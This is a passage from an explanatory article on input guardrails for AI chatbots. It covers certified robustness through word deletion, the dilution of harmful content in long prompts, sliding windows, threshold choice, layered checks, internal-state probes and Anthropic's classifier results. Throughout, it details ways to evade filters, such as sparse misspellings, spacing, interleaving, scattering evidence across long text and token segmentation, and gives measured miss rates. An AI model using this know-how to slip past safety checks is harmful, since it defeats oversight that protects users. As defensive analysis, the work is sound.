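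The proof becomes harder because adding or removing a word now also changes the deletion rate. The program has to try each radius in turn and check every combination of added, removed and replaced words before it can issue a certificate.

Huang and colleagues tested both versions on Yelp reviews, film reviews, spam and unreliable news. On average, the mean certified radius was more than 50% larger than with the earlier methods, and accuracy on unedited text fell by at most 2%. The improvement was greatest for long texts and slight for the shorter Yelp reviews.

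They also report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. That corresponds to only about four or five more word edits, because the figures in CERT-ED imply that each additional edit multiplies the number of covered texts by roughly 3 million to 15 million.

### Why short prompts get little protection

Deletion removes the evidence of harm along with the edits. At p = 0.9, "umbrella" remains in only a tenth of the copies of the umbrella question, so the filter's vote would miss the question even without any edits.

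Lowering the deletion rate, p, doesn't make certification possible. If a copy gets an "umbrella" vote only when that word survives, the share of such votes is 1 − p. Certifying a single replacement would then require 1 − p ≥ 0.5 + (1 − p), which is impossible. Certification has to fail here because replacing the only incriminating word removes the evidence.

Repeated evidence helps, but certification requires a lot of it. Suppose a long prompt contains several umbrella words, and a copy votes "umbrella" if at least one of them survives. At p = 0.9, the prompt needs nine such words for a radius of 1 and 33 for a radius of 6. With 33 words, the smoothed filter would withstand the loss of 26, since the remaining seven are enough to win the vote. The certificate guarantees only six because it must hold for any classifier, including one that behaves as badly as possible on the changed copies.

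Short prompts also limit the radius, however good the classifier is. At p = 0.9, 35% of the copies of a ten-word prompt lose all their words, and a sensible filter labels an empty text harmless. The harmful share is therefore at most 65%, and the radius at most 1. At the best deletion rate, the limit is 2. Many chat messages are about this short, whereas the average text length in the CERT-ED datasets ranged from 38 to 385 words.

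### What counts as one edit

The radius is counted in whatever units the program deletes, so six words and six tokens are different radii. If the program deletes tokens and "umbrolla" takes three tokens where "umbrella" takes one, changing a single letter uses up three edits because it replaces one token and adds two. Deleting whole words avoids this, and CERT-ED did so by splitting the text at spaces, independently of the classifier's own tokenizer.

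Putting spaces between the letters of "umbrella" turns one word into eight, which counts as eight edits and exceeds a radius of 6. A cleaner that closes the gaps before the vote solves this case, but the certificate then applies to the cleaned text and doesn't limit how much one edit to the raw text can change the cleaner's output. Chinese usually has no spaces between words, so a program for Chinese would need a unit other than the space-separated word.

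A small radius also offers little protection against interleaving. Inserting a new word after every word of a 228-word message takes 228 edits, while the median radius in the spam test was 6. Adding the same words in one block would also count as 228 edits, because the certificate ignores where edits occur. Paraphrasing can easily exceed the radius too. Huang and colleagues acknowledge in AdaptDel that edit distance only approximates similarity of meaning.

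### The cost of thousands of copies

CERT-ED and AdaptDel used 1,000 copies to choose a verdict and 4,000 to calculate the radius. At a deletion rate of 0.9, each copy has about a tenth of the words, so the classifier still processes about 500 times as much text as it would without smoothing. A guardrail that takes 14.3 milliseconds per request would need more than a minute to process 5,000 requests one after another. Shorter copies and parallel processing reduce the delay, but a chat service probably couldn't do this for every prompt.

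An operator can calculate certificates for a test set in advance and use fewer copies on live prompts. With 100 copies at p = 0.9, the classifier processes about ten times the original text. A small sample can give the wrong verdict when the vote is close, so close votes are good candidates for escalation.

### A certificate can protect a wrong verdict

A certified verdict is stable but not necessarily correct. If the umbrella filter labels nearly all the copies of a long message about umbrellas "harmless", the wrong verdict gets a large certified radius, and a few edits cannot correct it.

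Nearby prompts may also deserve different verdicts. Replacing one word turns the question about a cheap umbrella into the question about a cheap raincoat, so a filter whose block on the umbrella question has a radius of 1 must also block the raincoat question. In RS-Del, Huang and colleagues illustrate the same problem with "He likes cat" and "He hates cat". So for short prompts, a larger radius can be undesirable as well as difficult to achieve.

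A vendor should therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test prompts for which the verdict is correct and certified at a given radius. In the malware test, certified accuracy was 91% at a radius of 128 bytes. For a guardrail, the vendor should report it separately for harmful and harmless prompts, along with the deletion rate, the unit of editing and the lengths of the prompts. The published results cited here cover malware, reviews, spam and news, so they don't show what certified accuracy a guardrail would reach on harmful chat prompts.

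## Inspecting long prompts in which the evidence is thinly spread

Length helps the smoothing methods in the previous section, but it causes two problems for an ordinary guardrail. The prompt may be too long for the guardrail to process at once. Even if it fits, one harmful line may hardly affect the score of a text with thousands of harmless words. Both problems can occur without any misspellings, so edit density doesn't predict them. The share of the prompt that concerns the forbidden subject matters instead.

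### When a prompt doesn't fit

A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can read at once. Many main models can read a whole book, but Prompt Guard 2 reads only 512 tokens at a time, according to *AprielGuard* (2025), ServiceNow's report on its own guardrail. If the guardrail is a language model, its instructions also take up part of the window.

Suppose a user pastes a 10,000-token travel diary into the chatbot and adds one line asking which umbrella to buy. The guardrail has a window of 4,096 tokens.

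The simplest solution is to truncate the prompt and score only its beginning or end. This takes a single pass, but the guardrail checks only 41% of the diary, while the main model receives all of it. If truncation removes the umbrella question, the guardrail can't catch it.

The program can instead split the prompt into consecutive blocks, score each one, and flag the prompt if any score exceeds the threshold. Three blocks cover the diary. But a boundary between blocks can fall in the middle of the evidence, so one block ends with "something to keep off" and the next begins with "the rain".

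Sliding windows overlap to avoid this. Each window starts a fixed number of tokens, called the stride, after the previous one. With a window of W tokens and a stride of S, every passage up to a certain length appears whole in at least one window:

longest guaranteed passage = W − S + 1

With a window of 4,096 and a stride of 2,048, that is 2,049 tokens. For consecutive blocks, S equals W, so the formula guarantees only a single token. A prompt of L tokens that doesn't fit in one window needs this many passes:

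passes = (L − W) / S, rounded up, + 1

For the diary, (10,000 − 4,096) / 2,048 is about 2.9, which rounds up to 3 and gives four passes. Together the four windows contain about 1.6 times as much text as the diary.

Overlapping the windows doesn't help when the pieces of evidence are too far apart to fit in one window. If the diary's writer forecasts a week of rain in the first chapter and asks in the last where to buy "what I'll need", each window may look harmless. *Prompt Overflow* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that overlapping windows can still miss harmful content scattered across a prompt.

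### The case for sliding windows

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on two small open guardrails, argues for sliding windows. Cutting off the start of a conversation discards the earlier context, and cutting off the end discards the newest message, so an attacker can exploit either choice. Sliding windows cover the whole conversation without assuming where the harmful part is. The operator can also change the stride after deployment without retraining the model. A shorter stride gives more overlap but needs more passes.

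The report doesn't measure how accurately the guardrails classify windows. Its example of four passes for 10,000 tokens uses windows of 4,096 tokens, but the guardrails were trained on inputs of at most 1,200, so it is unclear how well they classify windows more than three times that long. Windows of 1,024 tokens would fit within the training length, but with a stride of 512, the same prompt would take 19 passes.

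*HaloGuard 1.0* also claims that the windows catch requests spread out so that each region looks safe on its own. This is hard to accept as stated, because if every window looks safe, none is flagged. The method can catch such a request only if one window is wide enough to contain the pieces that together make it unsafe.

Because of the delay, the report recommends sliding windows mainly for asynchronous monitoring, which runs separately from the live conversation. Such monitoring helps an operator find abuse, but the user may already have the answer by then. Running the windows in parallel would shorten the delay but would not reduce the total computation.

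### A test that separates share from length

Even a guardrail that can read the whole prompt may overlook a small part of it. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) measured this with a test called SafetyNIAH, short for "safety needle in a haystack". Each test input placed a labelled sample, either harmful or harmless, from a public safety benchmark in neutral text from English Wikipedia. The inputs ranged from 256 to 32,768 words (not tokens), with the sample at the start, at the end or at one of three points between. About 63% of the samples were prompts, and the rest were model answers.

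To keep the surrounding text neutral, the team first ran the Wikipedia passages through several guardrails and dropped every passage that any of them flagged.

They tested 13 guardrail models, two of them in both a strict and a loose mode, which makes 15 configurations. Here are five of them, with recall converted to error rates:

| Guardrail | Missed, 256 words | Missed, 1,024 | Missed, 4,096 | Missed, 32,768 | False alarms, 256 | False alarms, 32,768 |
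|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 16% | 18% | 19% | 31% | 19% | 20% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 8% | 11% | 13% | 50% | 33% | 22% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 12% | 15% | 20% | 67% | 15% | 5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 34% | 62% | 74% | 86% | 8% | 2% |
| WildGuard-7B | 14% | 24% | 86% | 100% | 16% | 43% |

Across all 15 configurations, the miss rate rose by an average of 50 percentage points between the shortest and the longest texts, while the false alarm rate fell by 1.3 points. Misses didn't increase steadily with length for every model. For example, one of Nvidia's guardrails missed more at 4,096 words than at 32,768.

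WildGuard's errors in the last row are partly a formatting problem. At the longest length, 40% of its outputs weren't verdicts, and the team counted each of these as an error, whether the sample was harmful or harmless. An operator who blocks every prompt without a readable verdict would therefore miss fewer harmful prompts than the table suggests, but would still block many harmless ones.

Adding neutral text makes the prompt longer and also shrinks the share of it that is harmful. To separate the two effects, Chen and colleagues made a second set in which they repeated each harmful sample until it filled the required length. Averaged over the 13 models, with strict mode for the two that had a choice, these were the miss rates:

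| Text around the harmful sample | 256 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | 24.0% | 74.9% |
| Copies of the same sample | 14.6% | 32.5% |

Length alone adds about 18 points, and length with a falling share adds 51, so most of the loss comes from dilution. The exact split is less certain because the control fills 32,768 words with 256 copies of a 128-word sample, and the extra evidence may hide some of the loss caused by length.

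The average miss rate of six guardrails also rose, by 33 to 41 points, when the filler was real chat conversations, program code or Chinese text instead of Wikipedia text. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (Chu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) also found that the detection rates of four external safeguards fell by at least 25 points when harmful text was blended with longer harmless text.

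SafetyNIAH always keeps the harmful sample in one piece, so its miss rates apply to diluted evidence. They may well be too low for evidence spread over several places.

### Why a small part gets lost

In the earlier example of a weighted average, "umbrella" gave a score of 6.0 among nine neutral words and 4.0 among 18. Among 1,000 neutral words, the same formula would give 0.1. Chen and colleagues looked for this effect inside six guardrails by measuring how much attention went to the harmful sample at the point where the model forms its verdict. As the text grew from 256 to 32,768 words, that attention fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level. The example predicts a much larger drop for a text 128 times as long, so the models evidently compensate to some extent. The margin of "unsafe" over "safe" also shrank, and the models missed more harmful samples.

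The three measurements moved together even after the team corrected for length, but that doesn't prove that one causes the next. Two interventions are better evidence. When the team hid all the filler and left only the harmful sample and the guardrail's own template visible, the six guardrails caught 70.2% of the samples instead of 47.8%. When they left the same amount of random filler visible instead, the figure dropped to 24.0%. Shortening the text is therefore not enough, because the harmful part has to survive the shortening. (The 24.0% also suggests that some of the flags on long prompts weren't responses to the harmful sample.)

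The team then amplified a few selected heads' attention to the harmful sample. Increasing it eightfold in 5% of the heads raised detection by 6.4 points, while the same change in randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. The selected heads contribute to detection, but adjusting them recovers only a small part of the loss.

### Two repairs without retraining

Chen and colleagues tested two ways to reduce dilution in an existing guardrail. One splits the prompt into consecutive blocks of 64 to 512 words and flags it if any block looks unsafe. The other sharpens the attention of the selected heads, so that tokens with high weights get even higher ones. Sharpening requires access to the model's internals, but a customer of a closed service can still split prompts into blocks.

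In both cases the guardrail first checks the whole text, and an "unsafe" verdict is final, so splitting can't lose a harmful prompt that the first pass caught. If the verdict isn't "unsafe", the program looks up the best setting for that length and type of text, which can be to do nothing, and may run the guardrail again. The table shows the averages for six guardrails on the part of SafetyNIAH that the team hadn't used to choose the settings.

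| Method | F1 | False alarms | Tokens processed at 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text only | 64.9% | 16.9% | 1× |
| With sharpened attention | 76.4% | 21.9% | 1.8× |
| With blocks | 82.0% | 29.4% | 2.9× |

Blocks improve F1 the most, but they also raise false alarms by almost three quarters. The team calls this a controlled trade-off. The trade-off looks better in F1 than it would in daily use, because 58% of the SafetyNIAH texts are harmful. False alarms matter much more when nearly all prompts are harmless.

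The benefit also depends on the guardrail. Across five benchmarks, inspecting prompts in blocks raised one Nvidia guardrail's average score by 40 points and left PolyGuard's unchanged. An operator should therefore first measure how much the guardrail's performance drops on long prompts, because if the drop is small, using blocks would add computation for little benefit.

### False alarms across many windows

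Every additional window is another chance for a false alarm. If each of n windows wrongly flags harmless text with probability f, and the windows err independently, the rate for the whole prompt is:

false alarm rate = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If the false-positive rate per window, f, is 1% and errors are independent, a filter that checks four windows wrongly flags 3.9% of harmless prompts, and one that checks twenty wrongly flags 18.2%. To keep the total at 1% with twenty windows, f would have to fall to 0.05%. That would take a much higher threshold for flagging, so the filter would miss more harmful windows.

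False alarms from windows of the same prompt are correlated, because neighbouring windows share text and a single odd phrase in the overlap can set off both. If each of twenty windows wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts, the share of harmless prompts flagged by at least one window could be anywhere from 1%, if all the windows flag the same prompts, to 20%, if no two windows flag the same prompt. The operator therefore has to measure this rate on its own harmless long prompts, grouped by length.

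The LongGuard experiment measured how large the effect can be. The figures below are the average false alarm rates of six guardrails when the program always split the text into blocks, with the number of blocks in brackets.

| Length of text | 512-word blocks | 64-word blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 256 words | 14% (1) | 22% (4) |
| 4,096 words | 22% (8) | 44% (64) |
| 32,768 words | 35% (64) | 75% (512) |

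If each of 64 blocks had the 14% false-alarm rate of a single block and erred independently, practically every text would raise an alarm. The actual rate was only 35%, mainly because most of the blocks contained only Wikipedia text that guardrails had already passed. Nobody screens real prompts in advance, so their false-alarm rate could rise faster with length. But the 14% starting point is probably high for ordinary traffic, because safety benchmarks deliberately include harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

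*AprielGuard* tested Prompt Guard 2 by splitting prompts into overlapping blocks of up to 512 tokens and using the highest score. The false alarm rate was 17% on public benchmarks of attacks, but 71% on the paper's own benchmark of agent workflows, which run to 32,000 tokens. The rate for Granite Guardian 3.2 5B also rose, from 16% to 90% on the same two benchmarks, although the report mentions no splitting for that filter. Much of the increase for both filters may therefore come from the unfamiliar content of the workflows rather than from splitting.

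### Giving the guardrail a view of the whole prompt

A guardrail with a longer context window can in principle connect the rain in the diary's first chapter with the shopping question in its last. ServiceNow trained the 8-billion-parameter AprielGuard on sequences of up to 32,000 tokens. On the agent workflows in the team's own benchmark, AprielGuard missed 9% of the attacks and falsely flagged 1% of the attack-free texts, while Llama Guard 3 8B missed 82% and falsely flagged 8%. The comparison favours AprielGuard because the same team designed its training data and the benchmark, and both include agent workflows.

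A vendor's stated context window is only the amount of text the model accepts. In SafetyNIAH, guardrails that accepted 32,768 words still missed most of the harmful samples at that length. A buyer can test for this by placing the umbrella question at several points in long harmless documents. A second set should contain documents whose subject becomes clear only when two distant passages are read together.

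Another approach is to combine evidence from different parts of the prompt. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used probes on the internal states of the main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The model's state at a late token can already reflect the tokens before it.

A basic probe scores every token and takes the average. Suppose 100 harmful tokens score 5 each and the other 9,900 score −1. The average is −0.94, so a probe with a threshold of 0 would classify the prompt as harmless. The team therefore replaced the average with maximums. In a design called MultiMax, several heads each take their highest score from anywhere in the prompt, and the probe adds these scores together. One head might respond to the rain and another to the shopping question, though real heads may not specialize this neatly.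 Both scores would count toward the total even if the passages were 6,000 tokens apart. A rule that flags the prompt if any single window looks harmful can't combine evidence this way. The disadvantage of MultiMax is that a long harmless text gives every head more chances to produce a high score.

MultiMax classified long prompts better than the averaging probes did, even though Kramár and colleagues trained the probes without long prompts. Including them would have increased the training cost more than tenfold. The researchers also tried sending only the uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash for a separate check. When they sent about 8% of the prompts, the combination had a lower weighted error rate than the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars were wide. The main results cover only cyberattacks, and the techniques did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

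An operator without access to the main model's internals can still combine the scores of separate windows. For example, they could flag a prompt if one window scores above 0.9, or if at least four of twenty score above 0.3. If harmless windows exceeded 0.3 independently 5% of the time, the second rule would add false alarms on at most 1.6% of harmless prompts. The true rate would probably be higher, because the windows of a long harmless article about the weather might all exceed 0.3 together. The second rule can detect weak evidence that repeats across windows, but it won't help if each piece looks completely harmless on its own.

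The operator can instead summarise the prompt so that a second check can read all of it. *HaloGuard 1.0* warns that the summary can drop details that matter for safety. This is a serious problem for the diary, because a good summary of 10,000 tokens about a journey could leave out one line about umbrellas. Asking the summarising model to list every request in the text should work better than asking for the main points. The operator can measure how often the summary keeps the umbrella line, and should keep the ordinary windows running in case the summary omits something. The summarising model also needs a context window long enough for the entire prompt.

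The remaining option is to refuse prompts that are longer than the guardrail can read in one pass. This takes almost no computation and suits a shop's chatbot, whose customers rarely need to send 10,000 tokens, but not a service that summarises contracts. An operator can choose the limit by checking the lengths of past prompts to see how many ordinary users it would have turned away. The operator should measure length with the guardrail's own tokenizer and count everything the main model receives, including earlier messages and attached documents. Otherwise each message could stay under the limit while the conversation grew far beyond the guardrail's window.

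A length limit does not prevent dilution in texts shorter than the limit. Llama Guard 3 8B missed 34% of the harmful samples in 256-word texts and 62% in 1,024-word texts. For a guardrail like this, the operator should either set the limit at the length where the miss rate starts to climb, which may be far below the context window, or inspect longer texts in blocks.

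## Choosing thresholds and combining defences

A small, fast guardrail will miss some edited prompts, however carefully an operator tests it, trains it and cleans its input. The system can still prevent harm if later checks catch what the guardrail misses. For example, an operator can run the fast guardrail on every prompt, send doubtful prompts to a stronger one, check the main model's answers, and review accounts that keep sending flagged prompts.

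Harm requires that the guardrail misses the prompt, that the main model understands it and complies, and that no later check catches the failure in time. The fast check and the stronger reader both make a miss less likely. The answer check and the account review raise the chance of catching the failure, although a review usually comes too late to stop the first harmful answer. None of these measures makes the main model less likely to comply, because that depends on its training.

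### A hundred harmful prompts in a million

Suppose a service receives one million prompts, of which 100 are harmful and edited and the rest are harmless. A filter with a false alarm rate of 0.1% wrongly flags about 1,000 of them. Even if it catches all 100 harmful prompts, there are ten false alarms for each true one, and only 9% of the flags are right. With h for the harmful share of prompts, d for the share of those that the filter detects, and f for the false alarm rate:

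share of flags that are right = h × d / (h × d + (1 − h) × f)

Raising the detection rate d from 80% to 100% lifts the share only from 7.4% to 9.1%. Cutting the false-positive rate f to 0.01% as well lifts it to 50%.

Small tests can't establish such low false alarm rates. If a filter raises no false alarms on n harmless prompts, its true rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Zero false alarms on the 250 harmless prompts in the Jev experiment would have shown only that the rate was below 1.2%. Showing a rate below 0.01% takes about 30,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms.

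Suppose a stronger reader checks the 1,100 flagged prompts, and the system blocks only those that the reader also flags. If the reader catches 90% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, the system blocks 90 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. The share of blocked prompts that are harmful rises from 9% to 64%, but the system misses ten more harmful prompts.

The 5% has to be measured on harmless prompts that the filter has already flagged. These prompts are unusual, such as a question about an "umbrella organisation", and the reader may wrongly flag them more often than ordinary prompts. If a reader wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary prompts, applying that rate to 1,000 of the filter's false alarms would predict that only one remains. If it wrongly flagged 20% of them, 200 would remain.

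### Escalating instead of blocking

A reader that receives only flagged prompts can't correct the filter's misses, so the operator has to lower the filter's threshold. The extra false flags are acceptable if a flag leads to a second reading instead of a refusal. In this invented example, the higher threshold flags 0.1% of harmless prompts and the lower one flags 5%. The reader catches 90% of the harmful prompts it receives. It wrongly flags 5% of the 1,000 harmless prompts with the highest scores and 0.1% of the others.

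| First threshold | Harmful prompts escalated | Harmless prompts escalated | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70 | 1,000 | 63 | 50 |
| Loose | 90 | 50,000 | 81 | 99 |

The looser threshold blocks 18 more harmful prompts, but it also causes 49 more false alarms and requires 49,000 more second readings. If the system blocked everything above the looser threshold without a second reading, it would refuse 50,000 harmless prompts.

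Ten harmful prompts still get past the looser threshold. A random 1% sample of the passed prompts, sent to the reader, would have only about a 10% chance of including any of those ten. It makes more sense to escalate prompts that an edit detector flags or whose score changes sharply after canonicalisation.

In the Gemini system for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds. The system passes prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model to decide. The upper threshold has to be high, because nothing rechecks the prompts above it. The team chose the thresholds by minimising a weighted sum of misses and false alarms, with the most weight on false alarms on ordinary traffic. They used different kinds of data from those in the final test, so that the thresholds wouldn't fit the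 test too closely. One combination had a lower weighted sum than the language model alone and cost about a fiftieth as much to run.

### When two checks miss the same edits

If either of two checks can block a prompt, harm requires both to miss it. It is tempting to multiply their miss rates, so that two checks that each miss 10% would together miss 1%. The correct formula is:

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

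If both checks miss exactly the same edits, the second factor is 100% and the combination still misses 10%. Real pairs usually fall between this case and full independence. Suppose four fifths of the edited prompts contain an easy kind of edit, which each check misses 2% of the time, and one fifth contain a hard kind, which each misses 42% of the time. Each check then misses 10% overall. Even if their errors are independent within each kind, together they miss 0.8 × 0.02² + 0.2 × 0.42², or about 3.6%, which is more than three times the 1% obtained by multiplying their overall miss rates.

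Results in *SoK*, the survey of guardrails by Wang and colleagues, show the same problem, with the main model's own refusals acting as the other check. Averaged over nine kinds of attack, a guardrail called GuardReasoner let 28.0% of the prompts through, and the unguarded main model, Llama-3-8B, gave harmful answers to 23.7%. Multiplying gives 6.6%, but the measured rate for the two together was 13.5%. Multiplying separately for each kind of attack and then averaging gives 12.4%, so most of the gap exists because the same kinds of attack defeated both. A single kind, an adaptive attack spread over several messages, accounts for three quarters of the 13.5%. (Adaptive attacks produce different prompts against different defences, so this comparison is not exact.)

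A fixed set of 315 requests in Bengali avoids that complication. The percentages imply that the main model gave harmful answers to 14 of them and that GuardReasoner missed 110, or 35%. If the failures were independent, GuardReasoner would have missed about 5 of the 14, but it missed 9. The numbers are small, but GuardReasoner was apparently more likely to miss the requests that the main model answered harmfully.

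An operator should run every check on the same edited prompts, whatever the other checks decide, and for each kind of edit, count the prompts that every check misses. Two guardrails with the same tokenizer or similar training data are likely to miss the same prompts. This count is still necessary when a classifier has a certificate, because the certificate covers only that classifier's verdict, and only up to a certain number of edits.

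### Using a language model's own scores

One candidate for the stronger reader is *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, April 2026), which asks a language model to grade how malicious a prompt is. It reads the scores that the model gives to every possible number token just before it writes one, and turns these into probabilities, rather than using the written grade.

Suppose the model answers the umbrella question on a scale from 0 to 9, giving 60% probability to "8" and 40% to "6", for an average of 7.2. Under a separate instruction, the model rates how harmless the prompt is, and the average is 2.0, which becomes 7.0 when reversed (9 − 2.0). The final score is the mean of 7.2 and 7.0, and the system blocks the prompt because the result, 7.1, exceeds the midpoint of 4.5. The instructions include graded examples that show the model what the numbers mean. The main version uses a scale from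 0 to 100 and drops the least likely numbers before averaging.

By default, the main model grades its own prompts. This suits edited text, because a model that can interpret "umbrolla" well enough to answer can probably also grade it. But a trick that gets the model to comply may also get it to give the prompt a low grade.

With Llama-3-8B in both roles, SelfGrader let through an average of 2.5% of the prompts from six kinds of attack. It took 0.77 seconds per prompt and needed about 640 megabytes of extra memory. The false alarm rate was zero on maths and programming questions, 1.4% on ordinary instructions, and 6.3% on harmless prompts chosen to look harmful. At the 1.4% rate, a million ordinary prompts would cause about 14,000 false alarms, so SelfGrader would work better as a check on escalated prompts than as the only check on every prompt.

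The team also tested token segmentation, which means breaking words into unfamiliar tokens by inserting symbols. These are the average shares of harmful prompts that got past three guardrails:

| Guardrail | Without segmentation | With segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 70.1% | 90.5% |
| SelfDefend | 43.7% | 43.1% |
| SelfGrader | 2.5% | 2.2% |

Segmentation raised SelfGrader's miss rate for jailbreaks written by hand from 1.3% to 9.1%, but lowered it for requests in other languages from 11.8% to zero. These changes offset each other in the average, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that segmentation doesn't weaken SelfGrader. SelfGrader may have flagged segmented prompts because it recognised the harmful content or because it treated the strange text itself as malicious, as Granite Guardian did with typos. Telling which would require testing harmless prompts with the same segmentation,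 and the published results include none.

SelfGrader's results also depend heavily on the model and the settings. With Vicuna-13B, an older model, it let through 18.5% of the attacks on average and 55.2% of the handwritten jailbreaks. Vicuna has single tokens only for 0 to 9, so it grades on a shorter scale. That doesn't explain most of the difference, because Llama-3-8B let through only 6.0% on the same scale. Reducing the weight of the maliciousness grade from 0.5 to 0.4 on Llama-3-8B raised misses on the handwritten jailbreaks from 1.3% to 36.9% and lowered false alarms on the harmful-looking prompts from 6.3% to 1.1%. An operator who changes the model would have to choose these settings again, using prompts kept out of the final test.

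### Reading the main model's internal states

A probe on the main model's internal states could detect a request that the guardrail misses. If the main model recovers "umbrella" from "umbrolla" in its early layers, as the word-recovery experiments suggest, a probe on a later layer works with the recovered meaning rather than the fragments of the misspelled word.

Probes also add very little computation, because the main model computes these states anyway. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 calculations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

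A team at Anthropic trained a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 to detect requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe scores the exchange token by token while the model writes its answer. During training, the team averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd token couldn't flag a whole exchange. They tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges by red-teamers (people hired to attack the system) who had not contributed to the training data. It did almost as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but flagged more harmless scientific requests.

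The probe's errors also overlapped less with the Haiku classifier's errors than a second separate classifier's did, so combining the probe with the Haiku classifier helped more than combining the two separate classifiers. The team chose the weights for each combination on the test data, which makes the results look somewhat better than they should, but equal weights did nearly as well for the combination with the probe.

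The September 2025 study *False Sense of Security* is the main reason for caution. Its probes had apparently learned typical phrasing, as an earlier section describes, and they also relied on trigger words. They raised false alarms on 40% to 80% of harmless questions with threatening vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). A larger main model didn't make the probes work better on new data. After training on one set of harmful questions, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 7.5% of the prompts in an unfamiliar set, and the probe on the 70-billion-parameter version caught 0.5%.

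Those were simple probes that read only the last token and had small public training sets. Anthropic's probe reads every token and has much more suitable training data, so the study doesn't show that it has the same fault. But Anthropic's test covered the same subject as the training data and did not separately measure the effect of sparse edits. David and colleagues found that a few typos lowered one probe's detection rate, so this effect needs measuring. An operator should test a probe with the same paired harmful and harmless edits as any other filter, and retrain it whenever the main model changes, because the new model's internal states will differ.

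### Checking the answer

Editing the question usually doesn't change the spelling of the answer. If someone asks where to buy an "umbrolla" and the main model replies with a list of umbrella shops, even a simple rule that looks for the word "umbrella" can catch the reply.

In the survey by Wang and colleagues, checking answers caused fewer false alarms than checking prompts but didn't stop more attacks. On harmless prompts that look harmful, WildGuard's false alarm rate was above 10% when it checked the prompt and below 5% when it checked the exchange after the answer. The answer often shows that an odd question was innocent. Attacks on Llama-3-8B succeeded 14.3% of the time with the prompt check and 15.8% with the later check. The survey didn't test the two checks together, which is the arrangement relevant here.

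A filter that waits for the complete answer delays it for every user, while one that checks the answer as the model writes it may stop it only after the user has seen part of it. An answer can also be misleading without its prompt, because a user can ask the model to disguise what it writes. Anthropic therefore replaced its separate prompt and answer filters with an exchange classifier, which first checks the prompt and then rechecks the growing answer together with the prompt.

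### What deployed systems refuse, cost and let through

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first system, which had one classifier for prompts and one for answers, both trained on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what the model may discuss. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 more refusals.

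The 2026 successor combines most of the parts described above. A probe scores all traffic and escalates about 5.5% of it to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score for an escalated exchange is a weighted average of the probe's score (55%) and the classifier's (45%). Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

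| Design | Relative compute | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The saving in the last row comes mainly from replacing the smaller classifier with a probe. In the design with two classifiers, the smaller one reads all traffic and uses about a third as much compute per exchange as the larger one, which reads about 10% of traffic. Together they use 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute that the larger classifier would need to read everything, and the smaller classifier accounts for 77% of that. A probe uses almost no compute, so nearly all that remains is the larger classifier's reading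 of the 5.5% of traffic that is escalated. The reduction is therefore 0.43 / 0.055, or about 8 times, which matches the team's reported figure. Anthropic estimates that the system adds roughly 1% to the compute used for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

The safety improvement is less certain. At the rate in the first row, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and there would be one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The designs were also tested on different Claude models, and the forbidden questions and rewards changed between some tests. In an estimated 1,736 hours of work, no red-teamer found a universal jailbreak for the final design, meaning one attack that obtained sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. Nobody in the reward programme found one for the two-classifier design either, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated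 tools.

Anthropic presents the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. The drop is about a third when compared with the 0.073% for separate classifiers in the same table, and the final design refuses slightly more than the two designs listed above it. The company's summary gives 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but in the paper it is a share of all traffic, or 500 refusals in a million prompts. If 100 of those prompts were harmful and the system caught them all, as in the example above, the other 400 refusals would be of harmless prompts.

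Some attacks also made the main model less capable. Two that Cunningham and colleagues examined lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 49% in one case and 32.3% in the other. A prompt that gets past every filter may therefore still produce a poor answer, but an operator can't count on this because the drop varied so much between the two attacks.

OpenAI also uses two stages, according to the same paper. A fast classifier decides only whether the content concerns biology, and one that needs more compute examines the content that does. Recognising a topic is easier than recognising bad intent, but sparse edits can hide the topic too. All the refusal rates and red-team results above come from Anthropic's tests of its own system. Those tests concern jailbreaks in general, so they don't give a miss rate for sparse edits.

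### Repeated attempts by one account

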